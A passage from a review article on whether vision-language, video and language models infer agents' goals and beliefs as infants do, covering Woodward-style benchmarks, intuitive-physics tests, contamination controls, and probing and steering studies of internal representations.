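*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) adapted Woodward's experiment for eight vision-language models. In each of 100 videos, an animate actor, such as a drawing of a girl or a dog, moved to one of two objects, and the objects then swapped places. The model received up to ten frames and two pictures of what might happen next, one with the actor at the same object in its new place and one with the actor in the original place, where the other object now stood. In another 100 videos, a pendulum pushed an inanimate actor, such as a ball, towards one of the objects.

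Treger and Ullman count "same object" as the right answer for animate actors and "same place" as the right answer for inanimate ones. They also tested 200 adults, who each judged one video. Of the adults' answers, 75% were right for animate actors and 81% for inanimate ones.

Because the two conditions require opposite answers, a model that always chose the same place would score 0% on one and 100% on the other. The table therefore shows how often each model chose the same object, assuming every reply named one of the two pictures. The scores come from a later revision of the paper that includes models from 2026.

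| | Chose the same object, animate actor | Chose the same object, inanimate actor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 19% | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 51% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 53% | −12 |

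Treger and Ullman emphasise that five of the eight models scored only 35% to 53% on animate actors. The models told animate from inanimate actors 98% of the time on average, so the researchers conclude that most of them recognise an agent but do not infer what infants infer about its behaviour.

This describes the last four models in the table well, but not Claude Opus 4.6. Despite its low score of 37%, it apparently did use the distinction, since it chose the same object about six times as often for animate actors as for inanimate ones. But it also had a strong tendency to expect any movement to repeat. GPT-5.2 had the opposite tendency and often expected even a ball to follow the object.

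The task is easier than BIB's version in that a model can recognise a girl or a dog from the drawing, whereas BIB's agents are plain shapes. It is harder in that the actor makes only one trip before the objects swap. Under the flat prior used earlier, one trip gives a probability of only 2/3 that the actor will choose the same object again. A forced choice also doesn't measure how confident the model was. The videos contain no walls and no second agent, so even Qwen 3.5 Plus's scores don't show that it would expect efficient movement or attribute a preference only to the agent that showed it.

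Treger and Ullman suggest that training on early concepts such as animacy could help. They compared two networks that saw the same seven frames. One first learned from labelled examples to classify actors as self-moving or not, then used this classification to predict where an actor would go. Its predictions were almost perfect. The other learned the whole task at once and reached about 60% accuracy with the smallest training set and 85% with the largest. However, the labels gave the first network the one distinction the task depends on, so the comparison shows that the distinction is useful but not how a model could discover it without labels.

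### Impossible events

In February 2025, Garrido and colleagues reported using surprise scores to test pretrained models' understanding of physics. V-JEPA, which predicts learned features, could distinguish possible from impossible events without any training on the benchmarks. Pixel-prediction models and multimodal language models, which take in images or video as well as text, performed near chance. The researchers propose that V-JEPA learned how objects behave without a built-in representation of objects.

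The advantage did not carry over to IntPhys 2. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* gave these scores in December 2025:

| Model | Training video | What it predicts | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from cameras worn by three young children | Features | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.73 million hours from several sources | Features | 52% |
| VideoMAE | The same children's recordings | Pixels | 53% |
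| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | Features | 54% |

People scored 96%. Neither predicting features nor training on thousands of times more video made a clear difference. In the examples the researchers plotted, the V-JEPA models' surprise rose and fell in almost the same way for the possible and impossible videos. Small, irrelevant fluctuations could therefore decide which video had the higher average surprise.

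Models may also have succeeded on the original IntPhys partly because of a shortcut in how its videos were rendered. Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the benchmark to remove this shortcut in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*. In November 2026, their model AVJ-WM scored 70.8% on the new version using only its prediction error, which is well above chance but far from solving the benchmark. The best other models they tested, including V-JEPA 2, did about as well.

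The same researchers introduced IntPhys-X, which combines sight and sound. In one task, the observer sees or hears drum strikes and must choose the matching clip in the other medium. The options differ only in the number of strikes. On real recordings, AVJ-WM's surprise scores picked the right option 80.7% of the time when the task tested number and 88.2% when it tested timing. On synthetic clips, it scored 48.0% and 43.5%. Gemini-4 Argon, which answered in words, scored lower than AVJ-WM on those real recordings but higher on real recordings that tested an object's size or material. Neither way of testing gave consistently better results. People scored between 86% and 99% on all of these tasks when they saw at least five frames a second.

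Models that generate video have done worse on a different kind of physics test. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 of these models pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes, such as a box just before or just past the point where it tips off a table. The model continued each picture as a video, and two vision-language models judged the outcome. A pair counted as solved only if both videos ended correctly. Random guessing would solve 25% of pairs, and always predicting the same outcome would solve none. In November 2026, the best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3%.

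A model can get this low score by drawing the same outcome for both pictures, without any reversed expectation about physics, so the score isn't equivalent to a very low pairwise accuracy on BIB. Luo and colleagues also moved the box in equal steps, only one of which took it past the tipping point. The video models changed their predictions about as often at the other steps as at that one. Gemini 3.6 Flash, answering in words about the same pictures, changed its prediction at 61% of the critical steps and 15% of the others. The 2025 finding that multimodal language models are near chance on intuitive physics therefore doesn't hold for every newer model or test.

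Luo and colleagues then gave the video models the correct outcome. The best model's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, so most of its failures came from failing to predict the outcome, and the rest from not drawing it properly. A test scored on generated videos needs a control like this, because a model might predict that an agent will go around a wall but fail to draw this.

### Why success with objects does not carry over

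Whether a box falls off a table depends on its present position. Luo and colleagues write this as a rule in which the outcome depends only on the state of the scene, s:

y(s) = 1 if m(s) > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here m(s) is the margin, such as how far the box extends past its tipping point. A model that measures the margin correctly needs no other information to make the right prediction. The right prediction about an agent depends on both the present scene and what that agent did before.

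A video model could therefore predict falling boxes perfectly and still be unable to predict agents. To predict an agent's actions, it would have to remember the familiarization trials, recognise the same agent after each break, and connect the agent's earlier choices with objects that have since moved. Its input clip would also have to include the agent's earlier trips. The encoder that Villar-Corrales and colleagues built takes four-second clips, which may be too short to show eight trips.

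Part of IntPhys-X comes closer to an agent test because the observer must first learn a rule from context. In one task, the context shows which sound goes with which movement of a character on a grid. The observer then hears a series of sounds and must choose the characters' correct final positions. Another task applies the same idea to cups that hide a ball, so the order of the moves matters. Gemini-4 Argon scored 60.9% on the first task, which an observer can solve by counting moves, but 50.8% on the cups. AVJ-WM, scored by surprise, was at chance on both. At 30 frames a second, people scored about 84% on each. The rules in these tasks apply to a whole scene, whereas an agent test would also require the observer to keep a separate record for each agent.

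Short clips limit tests of video generators too. For *SVBench*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned thirty psychological experiments into prompts for these models, but used only fifteen in their main test because the models typically produce clips of five to ten seconds. They left out Gergely's light-box experiment and the story of Sally, which both need several events. They kept detour reaching, in which someone must go around a barrier to get an object. They also removed words that gave away the expected behaviour from the prompts.

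Peng and colleagues found a clear gap between how plausible the videos looked and how sensibly the people in them behaved. Their overall score averages five yes-or-no judgements, three of which concern fidelity to the prompt, visible cues such as gaze, and picture stability. A video could pass those three and score 60% even if the person walked away from the object. To learn about goals from such a test, readers need the separate judgement on whether the expected behaviour appeared.

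### Infant studies retold in text

Language models can receive the agent's whole history in a few sentences. *Comparing Machines and Children* (Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues, 2023) reports text versions of twelve developmental experiments, written for LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters. The researchers described each scene that infants had watched and asked LaMDA a question about it. They ran each task ten times and scored the replies from 0 to 5.

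LaMDA averaged 4.2 on a version of the needless-jump experiment but 1.98 on one based on Woodward's work. This may be because the first requires only the general rule that people prefer direct routes, while the second requires keeping track of what a particular person chose. Kosoy and colleagues suggest instead that a model may need to see objects and actions, not just read about them, to understand them. One old model's scores on two tasks aren't enough to tell which explanation is right or how a model from 2026 would do.

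LaMDA's only perfect score, 5.0, was for preferring a character who helps over one who hinders. ManyBabies later failed to reproduce this preference in infants, so a language model can match a published claim about infants without behaving as infants do. Helpers are popular in stories and adult conversation, which is enough to explain why a model trained on text would favour them.

*BabyReasoningBench*, published in January 2026, scores probabilities instead of written replies. It puts each possible answer after the question, sums the log-probabilities of the answer's words, and picks the answer with the highest total. Its author, Kaustubh Dhole, tested two small GPT-2 models trained on 10 million and 100 million words of text chosen to resemble what children hear and read. They averaged 52% and 54% over 19 tasks.

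One of the tasks adapts the looking-time study by Onishi and Baillargeon, so it concerns an agent's false belief rather than its goal or preference. The smaller model got 82% of the questions right and the larger one 91%. On another false-belief task, the scores were 36% and 64%. Each task has only 11 questions, so one answer changes the score by nine points, but the spread also suggests that the wording matters a good deal. Dhole did not run any leading models on the benchmark, so the claim that these models find most of the tasks trivial is untested there.

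### The probability of an answer and the answer itself

For text, researchers can compute the log-probability score for each possible continuation of a story. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) calls this score surprisal. Researchers can compare the surprisal of two endings without asking the model to write anything.

A model can favor the ending that matches an agent's preference even when the story gives no evidence of that preference. Suppose a story says that a girl went to the red ball eight times and that someone then swapped the red and blue balls. It continues, "Next, she went to the ...". If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.30 and "blue" 0.10, their surprisals are 1.20 and 2.30 nats, a difference of 1.10. Suppose the model also reads the story without the eight trips and gives "red" 0.24 and "blue" 0.12. The difference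 is then 0.69 nats, even though the girl has shown no preference. Only the remaining 0.41 nats can be due to her eight trips.

If asked where the girl would go, this model would probably answer "the red ball" in both cases, which would hide the small effect of her history. Probabilities can also mislead, because adding up log-probabilities favours shorter answers, and a common word can score higher than a rare one for reasons unrelated to the agent. Dhole tried to give the answers in *BabyReasoningBench* similar lengths, but did not require it.

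Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), by Guo, Gu and colleagues, 25 multimodal models averaged about 4,000 tokens, or pieces of words, of reasoning per question. The probability a model assigns to an answer after this reasoning measures its confidence in a conclusion, and that conclusion may differ from what the model would have predicted at first.

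No published study appears to have measured both a model's probabilities and its stated answers on tasks about agents' goals. The nearest evidence is from physics tasks, where Qwen2-VL's probabilities were often almost even, which could not be seen from its answers alone.

### Models that have read the studies

Text on the Web probably includes descriptions of Woodward's bear and ball, the needless jump and Sally's toy, so a language model trained on it might give the right answer by recalling the published result. Kosoy and colleagues saw signs of this in their pilot tests, when LaMDA cited earlier papers in its replies. They then changed names, objects and colours; Sally and Anne, for example, became Rose and Eliza. These changes prevent a model from matching the exact words, but it could still recognise the plot.

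A stronger control is to change the story so that the right answer changes too. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) found that small changes to familiar stories made models of that time fail. For tests about goals, the infant experiments already include suitable changes. A new person can replace the first one, the toy can sit in front of the box instead of inside it, or the block can stand where the circle doesn't have to jump over it. A model that only recalled the famous result would give the same answer before and after the change. Altered versions also end up on the Web once researchers publish them, so each set is most useful when new.

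Training on descriptions of an experiment does not guarantee that a model will answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 was very probably trained on descriptions of Woodward's study, yet it chose the same object for only 37% of animate actors. Recall also poorly explains its 94% accuracy on inanimate actors, because Woodward's infants showed no clear expectation in that condition and so the published result did not supply an answer to repeat.

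Contamination can also come from general knowledge about what appears in a test. On IntPhys-X, Gemini-4 Argon correctly matched sounds with materials in 79.0% of real recordings but only 58.5% of synthetic clips that differed only in material. Villar-Corrales and colleagues suspect that the model remembers how familiar objects usually sound. A model could similarly expect a dog to go to a bone because dogs like bones, whatever this dog did earlier. BIB removes that cue by using plain shapes and objects with no usual connection.

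Models trained only on video cannot have read the papers, which is a good reason to test them on agents. The small models in *BabyReasoningBench* have a similar advantage, since their training text is small enough for researchers to search. However, Dhole used GPT-5.2 to write the questions, so the benchmark would be a weaker test of GPT-5.2 itself.

### Questions about goals

Question-answering tests check whether a model can identify an agent's goal, which it doesn't have to do to rank two videos correctly. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses animations in which two trapezoids chase each other, move objects or get in each other's way. Observers had to choose each trapezoid's goal from 36 possibilities, and people were right 78% of the time. In results published in March 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was less accurate than people, while an inverse-planning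 model with a physics simulator did about as well as people in three of the four types of scene.

This result agrees with AGENT and MuMA-ToM, where systems that reason explicitly about plans also did better than networks that answer directly. The three studies are not fully independent, because Tianmin Shu worked on all of them and all used behaviour from simulated agents. A network trained on the animations also took a familiar kind of shortcut. When two agents pulled the same object in opposite directions, it always misjudged their relationship, usually treating them as partners, apparently because they moved together.

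The results for GPT models seem to conflict. GPT-5.2 predicted the behaviour of Treger and Ullman's animate actors at least as well as adults did. In October 2026, a later model, GPT-6-astra, correctly answered only 46.1% of the questions about people in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, compared with 89.1% for human participants. One of the benchmark's questions asks why a man in a video stops running after a bus. The model has to write an explanation rather than choose between two pictures. When Guo and colleagues removed the images and videos, GPT-6-astra's score on the whole benchmark fell from 53.6% to 6.6%, so general knowledge and guessing explain little of its success.

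The two results are compatible if the difficulty lies partly in noticing relevant details, because Treger and Ullman's drawings contain almost nothing a model could miss. Guo and colleagues classified 8,573 wrong answers from all the models and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring something not shown, and 5% to faulty reasoning. A model that misses the departing bus will misjudge why the man stopped, even if it understands goals well.

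Comparing wrong answers can also help distinguish models with the same accuracy. In *LEVANTE-bench* (June 2026), Tan, Cardinal and colleagues gave models and children aged 5 to 12 the same picture stories about beliefs and emotions. They reported that larger models' patterns of answers were closer to those of more able children, while the smallest models' patterns were closer to those of less able children. Their method uses the full spread of answers over repeated runs. Applied to goals, it could distinguish a model that mistakes one plausible goal for another from one that answers at random.

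## What goes on inside a model that passes

Two models can get the same score on BIB or AGENT for different reasons, because the score depends only on which video in each pair produced the larger error. To learn whether a model represents the agent's goal, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a video and making a prediction. Hein and Diepold did this for their video transformer. Most other studies of this kind examine how language models represent beliefs rather than goals.

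### One ranking, many processes

In the preference task, a model could give the unexpected video the higher surprise score because it has inferred that this agent prefers red. It could also do so because it expects every agent to go to red objects, or because the agent is slightly harder to draw next to a blue object.

A perfect score rules out only the processes that would have failed at least one pair. Adding pairs therefore helps distinguish between competing explanations only if those explanations predict different rankings for some of the new pairs.

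A physics example from Xu and Cai shows that a correct ranking can mean little. The model passed because its error over the whole picture was 0.0007 higher for the impossible video. But in the area where the violation took place, its error was 0.032 lower for that video.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that no behaviour is enough to show whether a system is using a representation. In Yetman's example, Maha is driving home from work by a memorised route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven to the school from work. If she arrives home with the children, she may have used a mental map, but she may also have tried every road, or turned right at every junction out of habit and happened to pass the school. If she fails, she may still have had a good map, since roadworks could have blocked the way.

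A score far below 50% doesn't show that a model lacks the relevant information. The model may have the information and consistently use it wrongly, like someone reading an accurate map upside down.

### What would count as representing a goal

Suppose that some internal state of a network stands for "this agent wants the red object". Given how goals and preferences work in these videos, that state should have four properties:

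| Property | What a researcher should find |
|---|---|
| It persists when the object moves | The state still indicates red after the objects swap places |
| It belongs to one agent | The state indicates neither object when a new agent appears |
| It combines with new constraints | The state still indicates red when walls enclose the red object, but the predicted path leads to blue |
| It changes predictions when altered | Switching the state from red to blue redirects the predicted path to blue |

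HBToM has all four properties because its programmers stored each agent's preferences separately from the layout of the grid. For neural networks, BIB offers indirect evidence about the first three. The video transformer, for example, usually predicts that the agent will go to the preferred object in its new place, but it performs at chance when the agent changes. No video can test the fourth, because that requires changing the network itself.

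Yetman gives more general conditions. On this account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing in a form the system can use, if using the information enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in the situation, and if the state helps cause that behaviour. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes similar standards for beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. Some of these come in degrees, so a network could partly represent a goal.

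### Inside the video transformer

To find out which parts of familiarization mattered, Hein and Diepold gave their network a single familiarization trial and removed small patches of the video one at a time. After each removal, they measured how much the difference between its errors on the unexpected and expected outcomes changed. The network tended to rely on either the agent's last step or its first. In 52.6% of cases, the most important patch came from the last two frames.

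Reliance on the last step is compatible with goal inference. To save memory, the network receives only the three patches that change most in each frame, so the agent's arrival probably shows most clearly which object the agent chose. But removing a patch shows only that the network used something in it, which could be the object's colour or the place where the agent stopped. Reliance on the first step is harder to explain, because that step shows the direction the agent set off in but probably not the object.

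The network's design may also explain why one familiarization trial worked almost as well as eight. The network averages its results over the trials, so eight identical trials give the same average as one. By contrast, an observer using Bayes' rule with the flat prior from earlier would be 2/3 confident after one trial that the agent will choose the same object again, and 9/10 confident after eight.

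The network's errors with keys and barriers are evidence against the idea that it represented constraints. It often predicted that the barrier would vanish even though the agent had not used the key. In 47% of cases, it also at least partly predicted that the agent's first step would land on the key, which was usually far away.

Hein and Diepold then compared the network's activations after showing it an efficient agent and after showing it an inefficient one. The activations differed in the lowest layers, which process familiarization, but the difference almost disappeared in the higher layers. The network evidently received information about the agent's efficiency but made little use of it. A small remaining difference could still affect a prediction, but the network's nearly equal surprise at the two agents suggests that it did not.

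Finally, they trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to estimate the current positions of the agent, the goal object, the key and the lock from a layer's activations. The estimates were generally more accurate in deeper layers. Hein and Diepold conclude that the network seems to have learned to keep track of "agents, goals, and subgoals".

The probes support the weaker conclusion that the activations contain information about where things are. The input frames also contain that information, and the researchers report no control probes to show how much the network's training added. At least half of BIB's training episodes have only one object, so in those episodes a probe that finds the object also finds the goal. The results for keys and locks are just as ambiguous, because the agent often waits beside them until the barrier disappears. The goal was also harder to decode than the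 key and the lock in much of the network.

A better test would use trials with two objects. Researchers could train a probe to identify which object the agent prefers, then check whether the probe still picks out that object after the two swap places and stops doing so when a new agent appears.

### Probes with controls

A probe measures the information that activations carry. In Yetman's notation, the information that a state R carries about a feature z is

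I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

where H is entropy, or average surprise. If an agent is equally likely to prefer red or blue, H(z) is 0.69 nats. A probe that identifies the preference correctly 90% of the time leaves at most 0.33 nats of uncertainty, so the activations carry at least 0.37 nats of information about the preference. That is a fact about the activations, and the network may never use it.

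A large probe could also infer the goal itself from a copy of the agent's path stored in the model, even if the model had inferred nothing. Researchers therefore prefer small probes. They can also train the probe on a control task with arbitrary labels, where it can succeed only by memorising. If it does well on that too, its success on the real task is weak evidence that the model inferred the goal.

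*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested whether probes could predict the language model GPT-OSS-20B's next moves on a grid from its activations. After the model had written out its reasoning, a one-layer probe predicted the next move correctly 50.6% of the time and a two-layer probe 66.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Probe size was one of the controls. If the probes had been solving the navigation problem themselves, the largest should have had an advantage, but a four-layer probe was not consistently better.

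*CoSToM* (2026) takes a language model's activations while the model reads a conversation, inserts them into a second copy of the model, and asks that copy about the speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions. This covers more mental states than most probes do, but the second copy is as capable as the first, so a correct answer might come from an inference that the first copy never made.

Even a small probe can learn the wrong feature. Yetman describes an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes on a language model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. The probes were accurate until the researchers added "not" to the statements, when accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably learned a feature that only happened to correlate with truth. A goal probe could similarly learn distance if preferred objects were usually nearer.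 Yetman points out that such a probe still shows that the activations carry some information about the intended feature, though perhaps indirectly.

### Changing an internal state

The stronger method is to change an activation and see whether the model's output changes as predicted. For example, researchers can copy activations from one run into another, or steer the model by adding a fixed direction to its activations.

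Information can be easy to read from a model's activations without giving any control over its behaviour. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a readout that used activations to estimate how settled a model's next action was. The estimates correlated with the true values at 0.77, though the length of the reasoning alone correlated at 0.64. When the researchers added a direction associated with a particular action, the model switched to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as when they added a random direction. They knew of no direction that does steer this model, so the steering method may have caused the failure.

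Steering has worked in other systems. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes probes that read a network's planned moves in a box-pushing game. Adding the probes' directions to the network's early activations often redirected its behaviour, which is good evidence that it used those plans. However, the plans were the network's own, and an observer in a violation-of-expectation test has to represent another agent's goal.

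*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how language models track what different characters believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer, and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The model answers "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in the cup. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The researchers copied the activations at the last word of the second prompt into the first.

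Copying from a late layer changed the answer to "tea", so the late activations held the answer itself. Copying from a middle layer changed it to "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The middle activations apparently meant something like "the drink mentioned first", and the model used them to look up the drink in whichever story it had read. Further experiments indicated that the model binds each character to an object and its contents. This binding resembles the requirement that a preference belong to one agent.

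The "beer" result is impressive because the proposed mechanism predicted an answer that the model would not normally give for either story. But the main experiments used 80 simple stories that the model already answered correctly, and each story stated outright what each character did. The model didn't have to infer a hidden preference from a series of choices.

### A mechanism that also works for photographs

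An internal state can control a model's answers about beliefs without being specific to reasoning about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested this with three kinds of question. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before it moves to Juniper Lane, and the model has to say where she would look for it. In the second, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the model has to say where the picture shows it. The third uses Python code in which a variable either keeps an old value or follows an update.

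Attention heads are the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier words to later ones. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, mostly the same heads responded in all three tasks when an old record no longer matched the current facts. A separate group of heads in later layers retrieved the answer.

They then steered 22 of the heads they had identified in the belief task. A direction calculated from the photograph questions shifted answers about beliefs by 23.2 logits (the units of a model's raw scores for possible answers), compared with a random direction of equal size. A direction from the belief questions shifted them by 20.9, and one from the code questions by 15.6. Shuffling the directions among the heads almost eliminated the effect. The directions transferred less well to the other tasks. On the code questions, for instance, the belief direction had 36% of the effect of the code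 direction.

These heads therefore help the model track beliefs, but they are not specialised for it. Sahin and colleagues say that the model may also have belief-specific mechanisms they did not find, and that their results don't cover desires or intentions. The finding still matters for goals, because a state that tracks the object an agent wants might also track the object a magnet attracts.

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found similar sharing in three smaller models. Their sentences gave an object one colour in reality and another in a painting, a belief, the past or a hypothetical situation. Internal directions that controlled which colour the model reported in one of these contexts also did so in the others, with an effect well above that of random directions.

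Sutter and colleagues warn that any network can be shown to implement any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the match between activations and the algorithm can be. Steele and colleagues therefore allowed only linear matches and checked that their results held in contexts they had not used to find the directions.

*Mechanist* (2026) provides evidence for more specialised parts. It attributes confusion between facts and other people's beliefs to competition between attention heads. Disabling particular heads disrupted the corresponding kind of answer. This is compatible with Sahin's result unless the same heads turn out to be unnecessary for questions about photographs.

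A model's internal representations may also be unstable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which models' representations of the true situation were fairly stable, but their representations of other people's beliefs shifted with irrelevant changes in wording. A goal representation that changed whenever someone rephrased the story would not help much in predicting what an agent will do in a new setting.

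### Beliefs in grid videos

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the study whose materials are closest to BIB's. Its dataset, GridToM, pairs 1,296 short videos with written descriptions. The videos show two agents in a world of three coloured rooms. A white agent enters the red room while a yellow agent watches. The yellow agent then enters the green room and either closes the door or leaves it open, and the white agent moves to the purple room. The question is where the yellow agent believes the white agent is.

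Given both video and text, GPT-4o answered every question correctly when the door was closed, but only 6.2% when it was open. It nearly always chose the old room, as if it were repeating the answer to the familiar story about Sally regardless of the door. It would have scored perfectly on a benchmark that tested only false beliefs.

The researchers trained a probe on each attention head of two smaller models and could decode the yellow agent's belief from many of the heads. When they steered the most informative heads, the share of matched pairs in which the model got both answers right rose from 0.8% to 22.0% for LLaVA-Next-Video and from 23.6% to 31.2% for Qwen2-VL, compared with 99.8% for people.

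Those gains are real, but both models remain far from reliable, since guessing each answer independently would get both right 25% of the time. The figures for Qwen2-VL are also inconsistent. After steering, it reportedly answered 60.4% of the open-door questions and 97.4% of the closed-door questions correctly, which means it got both right in at least 57.8% of pairs. The published figures may come from different steering strengths, or one may be a misprint.

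The probe results could also have a simpler explanation. For the closed-door stories, the correct examples showed the scene from the yellow agent's viewpoint, with everything beyond the door hidden, while the incorrect ones showed the whole scene. A probe could separate the two by detecting which kind of picture the model had received. The improvement from steering suggests that the directions were somehow connected to the answers, and steering towards the all-seeing viewpoint helped less. But the study reports no control tasks for the probes, and it tests beliefs about location rather than goals.

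### A network with separate places for beliefs and desires

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to altering a represented goal. Its simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places of six types, such as places to eat. The network takes an agent's past and current routes and produces two lists of estimates: how much the agent prefers each place, and whether the agent believes each place is open. It then predicts the agent's destination from these lists and the current route.

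When the researchers replaced an agent's estimated preferences with an equal preference for all places of another type, the predicted probability of the agent going to a place of that type rose by 34 percentage points on average. The effect was about as large for agents that were not in the network's training data. Marking the agent's destination as closed in the belief list usually lowered the predicted probability of the agent going there, but did not consistently raise the probabilities of the alternatives. This second change resembles BIB's inaccessible-goal task, except that the constraint exists only in the agent's belief.

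The network's design sends the two lists directly into the prediction, so editing them was likely to have some effect. The direction of the effect is more informative, because the network had to learn that a stronger preference makes a visit more likely. But the belief list was not very accurate, and removing it changed the accuracy of destination predictions by less than one percentage point.

The network also learned what its lists should contain from the simulator's records of each agent's true preferences and beliefs. No such records exist for real people, and Doering and colleagues acknowledge that any finite set of actions fits many combinations of mental states. Their study shows that a network can learn an editable representation of goals when its designers supply the right answers, but not that one would form through video prediction alone. As of December 2026, no published study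 appears to have altered a goal state inside a neural network that passes BIB or AGENT.

### Whether the inside matters

Some philosophers would say this search is too demanding. Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does. On a similar view, a model observing an agent represents the agent's goal if it predicts the agent's behavior correctly across a wide enough range of situations, whatever the model's activations look like. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* sets conditions on internal states but grants that many accounts of belief don't require them.

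The infant experiments give this view some support. Psychologists credit infants with expectations about goals almost entirely from their behaviour, and nobody has edited a preference inside an infant's brain. Psychologists still disagree about whether infants treat a goal as an outcome or as a desire, but few would require a brain intervention before crediting infants with either. Requiring one for a model holds it to a higher standard than infants.

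One reply is that infants also imitate and act on what they have seen, so their looking is not the only evidence about them. More importantly, the predictive view requires predictions to be general, and no set of videos covers every new agent, wall and object. The video transformer's errors with keys show how a high score can depend on regularities that would not hold elsewhere. Evidence from inside a model can help researchers anticipate such failures, so it is useful even to someone who thinks only the predictions matter.

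*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses other accounts, in which internal states represent the world partly by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. Its main example is a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. On the simplest of these accounts, the video transformer represents where objects are. It would represent an object as the agent's goal only if its activations also carried information about which object the agent was trying to reach.

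Yetman's conditions fall between these positions because they require both robust behaviour and an internal state that helps cause it. How robust the behaviour must be depends on what researchers want to explain. A network that handles every ordinary BIB layout could meet the standard for explaining BIB scores and still fail to interpret people's behaviour reliably.

### Surprise without feeling

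None of these accounts gives a reason to think that a model with a high surprise score feels surprised. The surprise that Garrido and colleagues report for V-JEPA is a prediction error they calculated to score the test, and the model doesn't need to register or respond to it.

The same calculation works for things that nobody thinks have feelings. If a printed weather forecast gives a 5% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast gets a surprise score of 3.0 nats, the same score a model gets when an agent takes an object to which the model gave a 5% probability. A larger prediction error is not evidence for or against an AI model having feelings. Evidence about internal mechanisms doesn't change this, and Prakash and colleagues caution that their findings about how language models track beliefs are not evidence of sentience.
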